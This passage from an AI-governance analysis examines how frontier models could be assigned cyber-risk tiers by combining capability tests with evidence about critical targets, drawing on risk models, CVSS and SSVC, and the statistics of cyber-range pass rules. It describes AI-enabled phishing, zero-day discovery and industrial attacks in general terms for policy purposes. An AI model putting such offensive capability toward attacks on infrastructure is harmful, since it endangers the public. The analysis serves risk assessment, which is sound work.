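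Keeping these nodes connected matters because attackers with different skills choose different victims. Suppose novices make 90 of 100 attempts, all on small firms, and succeed 5% of the time, causing $2 million in harm per success. Skilled attackers make the other ten, all on utilities, and succeed 20% of the time, causing $200 million per success. The expected harm is $409 million. Multiplying the 100 attempts by the average success rate (6.5%) and the average harm at stake ($21.8 million) gives only $142 million. Separate grades for capability and target would also lose the link between attackers' skill and their choice of victim. Anterola and colleagues partly avoid this error by calculating each type of attack separately.

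Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their case study. They cite an experiment in which fully automated AI phishing got 54% of recipients to click, the same as human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. On a capability test, this would count as a large increase in danger. But in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a company's filter did as well, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages would get through and be clicked. The danger therefore depends on the victim's filter as well as the model's skill, and a network can include both.

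The example network in the case study ends at whether an employee opens a malicious email. It doesn't include what happens next or whether the employee works for a hospital or a café, so it doesn't estimate harm. Jackson and colleagues found plenty of evidence in published reports but no standard way to turn a model's test results into probabilities. They also point out that there is no dataset for checking a network that predicts intolerable harm.

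### Asking experts

Where data are missing, researchers can ask experts to estimate the probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent for this. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that methodology to nine scenarios, each a Bayesian network for a particular combination of attacker, target and method. One scenario covers a criminal gang extorting small firms, and another a highly capable group sabotaging a large utility.

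The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts estimated, for instance, how likely an attacker would be to break in with help from a model that could solve a particular benchmark task. For each number, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers.

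The small-firm ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human experts only for that scenario. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different invented experts.

On these estimates, the AI of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. It reduced expected harm in state espionage and in ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts, who thought that current AI might hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the baseline did. No single factor explained most of the change across the nine scenarios, but attempts, success rates and damage each mattered in some.

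On the scenario that both groups answered, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. That may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. It is still a problem for any combined estimate, because capability affects the chance of success, but how much a target matters depends on the quantities that experts agree on least.

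Murray and colleagues paired some scenarios to see whether AI would lead attackers to larger victims. They found little sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of groups attacking large facilities rose more than the number attacking small ones, but successful attacks rose less on large facilities than on small ones. These comparisons rest largely on simulated experts, so they are weak evidence either way.

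The method also has trouble with new combinations of attacker and target. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs who attack a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and there is nothing for an expert to multiply. But someone who grades by target would worry about a model that made such attacks possible. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but they think comparisons between scenarios may already help decide which risks to tackle first.

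### When an average hides a disaster

Two models can have the same expected harm and still pose very different dangers. Suppose one model enables 500 thefts of $2 million each per year. Another usually does no harm but has a 1% chance each year of enabling an attack that costs $100 billion. Each causes an expected $1 billion of harm a year.

There is a case for treating them alike, since the owners of the 500 firms suffer real losses and a government that weighs many risks over many decades could reasonably care about the total. Jackson and colleagues also criticise existing thresholds for focusing on unlikely, extreme attacks and neglecting common ones.

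The case for treating the second model more strictly seems stronger to people who have to deal with the consequences. Insurers and repair crews can handle 500 thefts, but a single $100 billion attack could overwhelm them. If every hospital in a region closes at once, patients have nowhere to go. Money is also a poor measure of such an event. Murray and colleagues express all harm in dollars for simplicity, but they accept that attacks on infrastructure could kill people.

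The 1% is also much harder to check than the number of thefts. If the true chance were 5%, the expected harm would be $5 billion a year, but there would still be a 60% chance of ten years without an attack. A regulator could take those years as evidence that the model was safe.

Past attacks give little guidance on the worst cases. In a report summarised on the *Threat Modeling* page of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Matthew van der Merwe considers a catastrophic attack on the US power grid that blacks out about 100 million people for roughly a week. That would be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The record may also be out of date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size between 2017 and 2024.

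Even a disaster that has happened can look very small in an annual average. An attack like NotPetya, causing $10 billion in damage once a decade, adds $1 billion a year, or 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline.

The choice of average matters too. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) uses median losses, because a few enormous incidents pull up the mean. The median suits a company that wants to know what a typical incident costs. But if 99 attacks cost $100,000 each and one costs $1 billion, the median is $100,000 and the mean is about $10 million. An estimate of total harm needs the mean, because multiplying it by the number of attacks gives the total loss.

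One remedy is to study extreme attacks separately. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* does this for worms like NotPetya that spread by themselves and destroy data. It identifies the main obstacle as writing exploits that work on widely used software, need no action by the victim and give the attacker extensive control. It then considers who would be willing to release such a worm and how much damage would follow, using a pilot survey of security experts and forecasters. A developer can test whether a model can write such exploits, so this approach links a capability to a disaster without averaging the disaster's harm with the harm from phishing.

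Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. This measure separates the two models, because the chance of losing more than $10 billion in a year is close to zero for the model that enables thefts and 1% for the other. A developer could also estimate the chance of a single incident costing more than $1 billion, which would match SB 53 better than an annual total does. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also notes that risk managers don't have to reduce a risk to one value, and warns against settling too early on simplified scores.

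Estimates of this kind would give the target more weight, since an attack on a small firm can hardly cost $1 billion unless it spreads. They would still depend on expert judgement about events that have never happened. Someone would also have to decide whether a 1% chance is acceptable, and Jackson and colleagues think society should decide that, not statisticians.

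## How could tiered thresholds use both?

The most promising way to use both is to set a model's minimum tier by its capability, then raise the tier if evidence about critical systems warrants it. This doesn't require estimating the danger in dollars. Security teams already make similar decisions when they choose which software flaws to fix first.

### How security teams score a flaw

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) covers 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's regular security updates, about 150 a month. A hospital that runs Microsoft's software alongside many other products can't fix every flaw at once, so it needs a way to rank them.

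The most widely used ranking is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. A non-profit called FIRST runs it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the software's maker usually sets a base score, which reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much control an attacker gains. The maker doesn't know where customers will install the software, so the base score assumes a reasonable worst case.

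The owner can then adjust the score for hardness and criticality separately. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives a score of 9.3 to a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device. If the device sits behind a firewall, the score falls to 8.7. Adding a system that blocks recognised attacks lowers it to 7.7.

The owner rates a system's criticality by how much it would matter if the system leaked information, lost control of its data or stopped working. The guide's low-stakes example is the screen that shows the menu in a staff cafeteria. The menu is public, and if the screen fails, employees can ask what's for lunch.

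Every system counts as highly important until its owner says otherwise. The owner can therefore lower the score by rating a cafeteria screen as unimportant, but can't raise it by rating a patient database as important. The exception is human safety, because the owner can separately record that an attack could predictably cause a major injury. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4* shows that this single entry puts the flaw in the highest of three classes for harm beyond the vulnerable system. According to SecurityWeek, FIRST presented the safety entries as a way to make CVSS more useful for operational technology. The maker can also flag a safety danger, but doing so never changes the score.

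NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* describes CVSS as a measure of severity, not risk. The hospital can't tell from a score of 9.3 how likely an attack is or what to do about it.

### One flaw in an office and a hospital

The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. The version from CISA (2022) asks four questions:

1. Is anyone exploiting the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
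2. Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
3. Does the flaw give partial or total control of the software?
4. How much do essential work and public well-being depend on the software?

The answers lead to one of four decisions. "Track" means fixing the flaw at the normal pace, and "Track*" means doing the same while watching it more closely. "Attend" means fixing it sooner than normal. "Act" means fixing it as soon as possible, with the organisation's leaders involved.

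Suppose a file-sharing program has a flaw that gives an attacker total control. Criminals are already exploiting it, but they have to tailor the attack to each victim. Three invented users of the program would reach different decisions:

| User | Role in essential work | Effect on well-being | Combined rating | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **An office that stores holiday photos** | Minimal | Minimal | Low | Track |
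| **Two clinics that send appointment letters** | Support | Minimal | Medium | Attend |
| **A hospital that sends test results to surgeons** | Essential | Material, because patients could be injured | High | Act |

The flaw and the attackers are the same in all three rows. CISA's full table has 12 combinations of answers to the first three questions. Changing the fourth answer from low to high raises the priority in 11 of them and leaves it unchanged in the other. But high importance alone isn't enough for "Act", which also requires active attacks.

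CVSS scores missing information as the worst case, while CISA tells analysts to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events. An AI tier would also need a rule for such gaps, because many models have never been given an industrial test.

AI developers can't copy either system directly, because they know their product but not where attackers will use it. They are more like the maker of vulnerable software than a hospital that runs it. So evidence about targets would have to come from elsewhere, such as a test on industrial controllers or a confirmed attack on a utility.

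### Five ways to combine the two

A scheme for AI models could combine capability and target in at least five ways:

- Capability only: a model moves up if it can perform difficult attacks.
- Target only: a model moves up if there is evidence that it can disrupt critical systems.
- Either one: a model moves up if it meets either condition.
- Both required: a model moves up only if it meets both conditions.
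- Minimum plus raise: capability sets the minimum tier, and evidence about critical systems can add a tier but not remove one.

Some published thresholds already follow these patterns. Amazon's uses capability only. Part of Magic's threshold, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, can be met by either capability or target, because it covers a tenfold fall in the cost of finding zero-days "or breaking critical infrastructure". OpenAI's zero-day route to Critical requires both capability and target.

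The table applies all five rules to four invented models. Tier 1 means ordinary refusals and monitoring. In tier 2, the developer also blocks risky security work for unverified users. In tier 3, only vetted organisations can use the model for security work. In this table, an untested ability counts as no evidence.

| Model | Capability only | Target only | Either one | Both required | Minimum plus raise |
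|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pump model:** weak in general, but can operate poorly protected industrial equipment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Zero-day model:** finds zero-days, but nobody has tested it on OT | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Strong model:** finds zero-days and can operate industrial equipment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Weak model:** can do neither | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### What each rule gets wrong

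Grading by capability alone leaves the pump model in tier 1. This mistake helps engineers at small utilities, who can use the model freely, but it endangers the public, because someone who wants to stop the pumps in a hundred towns can use it freely too.

Grading only by target would mean releasing the zero-day model with light safeguards because nobody has tried it on a controller. That is a poor reason to relax safeguards, because the criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline stopped a critical service without needing industrial skill.

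Requiring both conditions restricts the fewest defenders, but it misses the pump model and the zero-day model. It also gives developers a reason not to run industrial tests, because a model that nobody has tested can't meet the second condition. Target-only grading creates the same incentive.

The either-one rule catches all three dangerous models, but security teams lose easy access to the zero-day model and water engineers lose easy access to the pump model. The rule also puts the strong model in the same tier as the pump model, although the strong model can do far more. The target condition has to measure uplift, or nearly every model would move to a higher tier, including the weak one.

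Minimum plus raise gives the same results as the either-one rule for three of the four models, but the fourth, the strong model, reaches tier 3. The extra safeguards could also match the evidence. For example, a raise for the pump model might restrict only industrial work. Among the 1,000 security testers in the earlier example, this would affect the 20 who test water plants.

Evidence about targets shouldn't lower a tier, because a failed test gives much less information about a model than a successful one. A model that fails on four controllers might still succeed on a fifth, and its general skills would still work against a hospital's office network. Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks has a similar asymmetry, since reviewers can raise the calculated grade.

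This rule also leads to mistakes, which mostly harm defenders. A test might exaggerate the danger to real plants, and water engineers would then lose access needlessly. Reviewers should be able to withdraw a raise when its evidence turns out to be wrong, which would return the model to its minimum tier.

The zero-day model also shows that developers still have an incentive not to test. Its developer avoids tier 3 by never running an industrial test. Assuming the worst when a result is missing, as CVSS does, would fix that, but no public test exists for medical equipment, so every capable model would stay in tier 3 indefinitely. A better rule would list the tests a developer must run before release and raise a model's tier for a missing result only if that test is on the list.

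### A ladder for the minimum tier

Anterola and colleagues propose three shared minimum thresholds, each higher than the last, that could supply the capability part: assisted multi-step operation, autonomous discovery of flaws, and autonomous intrusion into hardened targets. None of them depends on what the target is used for.

They want all developers to use the same tiered thresholds because similar models now get different treatment. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards under its framework. Claude Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, but Anthropic's main policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic could still choose to restrict the model, but a shared threshold would have required safeguards for both models.

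Systems need not reach the tiers in a fixed order. Anterola and colleagues cite TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed zero-days in open-source software. That result meets the standard for discovering flaws but doesn't show that the system can break into a hardened network. They also cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, though its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. They therefore want separate tests for finding flaws and writing exploits.

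For discovery and exploitation, they suggest CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks based on real flaws. They describe it as far from saturated because the best success rate in a 2025 study was about 20%. But they also report that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own set-up, so the full set may have much less room for improvement than a 20% success rate would leave.

The lowest rung is called "assisted multi-step operation", but a model reaches it by completing The Last Ones, a range where it works through all 32 steps alone. A model could be very useful to a human attacker and still never complete the range. Anterola and colleagues also describe this range as their test of end-to-end intrusion, although it isn't hardened. The top rung needs something closer to AISI's newer hardened range.

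### Why a single success is enough

A model reaches the lowest rung when its rate of completing The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens per run, is "distinguishable from zero". Anterola and colleagues test this with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to find the range of true success rates that fit a result. The lower end of the interval must be above zero. They chose this test so that the outcome wouldn't depend on "a single noisy draw".

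It still does. The lower end of a 95% interval is the true rate at which a result at least as good would happen only 2.5% of the time. For one success in ten runs, that rate *p* satisfies

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025

which gives p ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25%. This is tiny, but it's above zero. The same happens with any number of runs, because a model with a true rate of zero could never succeed even once. With no successes, the lower end is exactly zero. The rule therefore reduces to "at least one completion".

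A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of succeeding at least once in ten runs. If evaluators tested two identical copies in ten runs each, the copies would get different grades 48% of the time. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, and that one run would be enough for it to reach the rung.

The result also depends on the number of runs. With 20 runs instead of 10, the same model, which succeeds in 5% of runs, would reach the rung 64% of the time, so a developer that tested more thoroughly would be more likely to face restrictions. Anterola and colleagues want evaluators to fix the number in advance. That would stop a developer from choosing a convenient number afterwards, but whether the model reaches the rung would still depend partly on luck.

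A threshold of "at least one completion" is still defensible. One success proves that the model can do the task, and no model had done it before 2026. Anterola and colleagues also argue that a yes-or-no boundary is harder to dispute than a particular rate. If regulators want a rule that cautious, they should state it without a confidence interval, which adds nothing.

### Setting a minimum success rate

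The alternative is to set a minimum success rate and require the lower end of the interval to exceed it. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is approaching them, and a rate would show this better than a single success.

Anterola and colleagues mention a 5% minimum success rate as an example but reject such numbers because somebody would have to defend them. One way to defend 5% is to compare the cost of using a model with the cost of hiring a human expert. If an expert charged $100 an hour, the 20 hours of work in The Last Ones would cost $2,000. A model at $85 a run, the price with Claude Opus 4.6, would be cheaper if it succeeded more than about 4% of the time (85 ÷ 2,000). A 5% minimum is therefore close to the break-even point, though a real attacker would also worry about failed attempts alerting the victim.

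The results for ten runs would be:

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval for the true rate | Lower end above zero? | Lower end above 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | No |
| **2** | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No |
| **6** | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes |

Three successes would be just enough, because the lower end would be 6.7%. One lucky run would no longer decide the grade, but the rule would now miss dangerous models because ten runs are too few. A model with a true success rate of 20% gets fewer than three successes in ten runs about 68% of the time.

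With 100 runs, evaluators could drop the interval and apply the tier if the model succeeded at least five times. The table shows how often evaluators using each rule would apply the tier to models with different true success rates.

| True success rate | At least 1 in 10 | At least 3 in 10 | At least 5 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2%** | 18% | 0.1% | 5% |
| **5%** | 40% | 1% | 56% |
| **10%** | 65% | 7% | 98% |
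| **20%** | 89% | 32% | Almost 100% |

The 100-run rule is much better at separating a 2% model from a 10% one. Under any rule, a model right at the minimum could be graded above or below it. At $85 a run, the test would cost $8,500, which is trivial for a company that trains frontier models.

More runs reduce only the effect of luck. A hundred attempts on one simulated network still don't show how the model would do on a different one.

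### What to decide before testing

The compute budget is the first thing to settle, because Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% from raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at 100 million might succeed at a billion. A token limit makes models easy to compare, but an attacker's budget is in money. At the prices AISI reported, $85 buys 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 and about 7 billion with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Evaluators could run the comparison with a fixed number of tokens, repeat it with a fixed amount of money, and use the higher result to set the tier.

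Evaluators should specify the test set-up just as precisely: the cyber range, its defences, the model's tools and the number of runs. They should report every run. They should also switch off the model's refusals, because the tier is meant to reflect the hazard before safeguards are applied.

Uplift should be measured against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and its cyber thresholds could also use a fixed year. The Frontier Model Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model, but changing the reference with every release would let risk build up gradually. For evidence based on targets, the baseline should include simple scripts, so that trying a known factory password doesn't count as a new danger.

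Someone also has to judge the evidence about targets. In CVSS, the owner of a system rates its importance because the software's maker can't. Water utilities similarly know whether a laboratory controller resembles their own and how long a repair would take. But utilities have an incentive to call their own sector critical, and an AI developer wants to release its model. A panel could include both, with independent members holding the majority.

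The panel would need a written standard, such as sustained harm on at least two kinds of controller or a confirmed attack in which the model made a substantial difference. It would also need a deadline, perhaps 30 days. If the panel missed it, the developer could release the model at its minimum tier, so nobody could block a release by stalling.

Finally, the tiers need a review date. CISA advises analysts to time-stamp their answers about exploitation because the situation changes. The Forum wants developers to update their threat models as new incidents and test results appear. An annual review would suit most changes, but an earlier one would make sense if the best models saturate a test or an open-weight model reaches a tier's capability level. In the open-weight case, reviewers could lower the minimum.

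### The case against adding targets

This complexity may not be worthwhile. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, SSVC and two systems that estimate how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The four systems agreed very little on the same 600 flaws, even about which were most urgent. A security team could therefore justify quite different priorities by choosing a different system.

The more elaborate methods didn't always do better, either. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, for example, uses many kinds of data to estimate the chance that a flaw will be exploited within 30 days. Koscinski and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of the flaws CISA listed as exploited had ever received an estimate above 50% before they were listed. CVSS, which is simpler, tended to give such flaws higher severity scores.

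This is only indirect evidence against adding targets. The four systems measure different things, so their results should differ somewhat. A flaw can be severe but unlikely to attract attackers. The study also didn't test whether adding a target's importance to a score leads to worse decisions.

Collecting the information is a more practical problem. According to FIRST's guide, few outside sources can tell an organisation how its own systems are set up, and keeping accurate records of this takes considerable work. An AI developer would need this information for thousands of organisations it has never dealt with.

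Every added factor also gives people something to argue about before a release, while a count of successful runs leaves them much less to dispute. A developer could claim that the test controller was obsolete. A utility could claim that its plants were uniquely exposed, and a competitor might support the utility to delay a rival. Defenders would wait for the model while the panel heard these claims.

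Under minimum plus raise, a developer that won every dispute about targets would still have to apply the safeguards for its model's capability, so the public would be no worse off than under capability-only grading. Defenders would be less protected, because an overcautious panel could raise too many models. The deadline and the written standard would help, but the panel could still misjudge.

A simpler option is to add industrial tasks to the capability tests and move a model to a higher tier if it scores high in any category. The pump model would then move up without a panel. Averaging the results wouldn't work, because the model's failures on other tasks would offset its one dangerous skill. The any-category rule would probably capture most of the benefit for skills that a laboratory can test, but it would miss evidence from real incidents and from companies like Change Healthcare, whose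 importance is unrelated to industrial equipment.

The choice depends partly on how common models like the pump model are, which nobody knows. If industrial skill almost always rises with general hacking skill, a panel would rarely change a tier and wouldn't justify its cost. Frenos found large differences between frontier models when it asked them to plan industrial attacks, so developers should measure how closely the two skills rise together before they decide that capability alone is enough.
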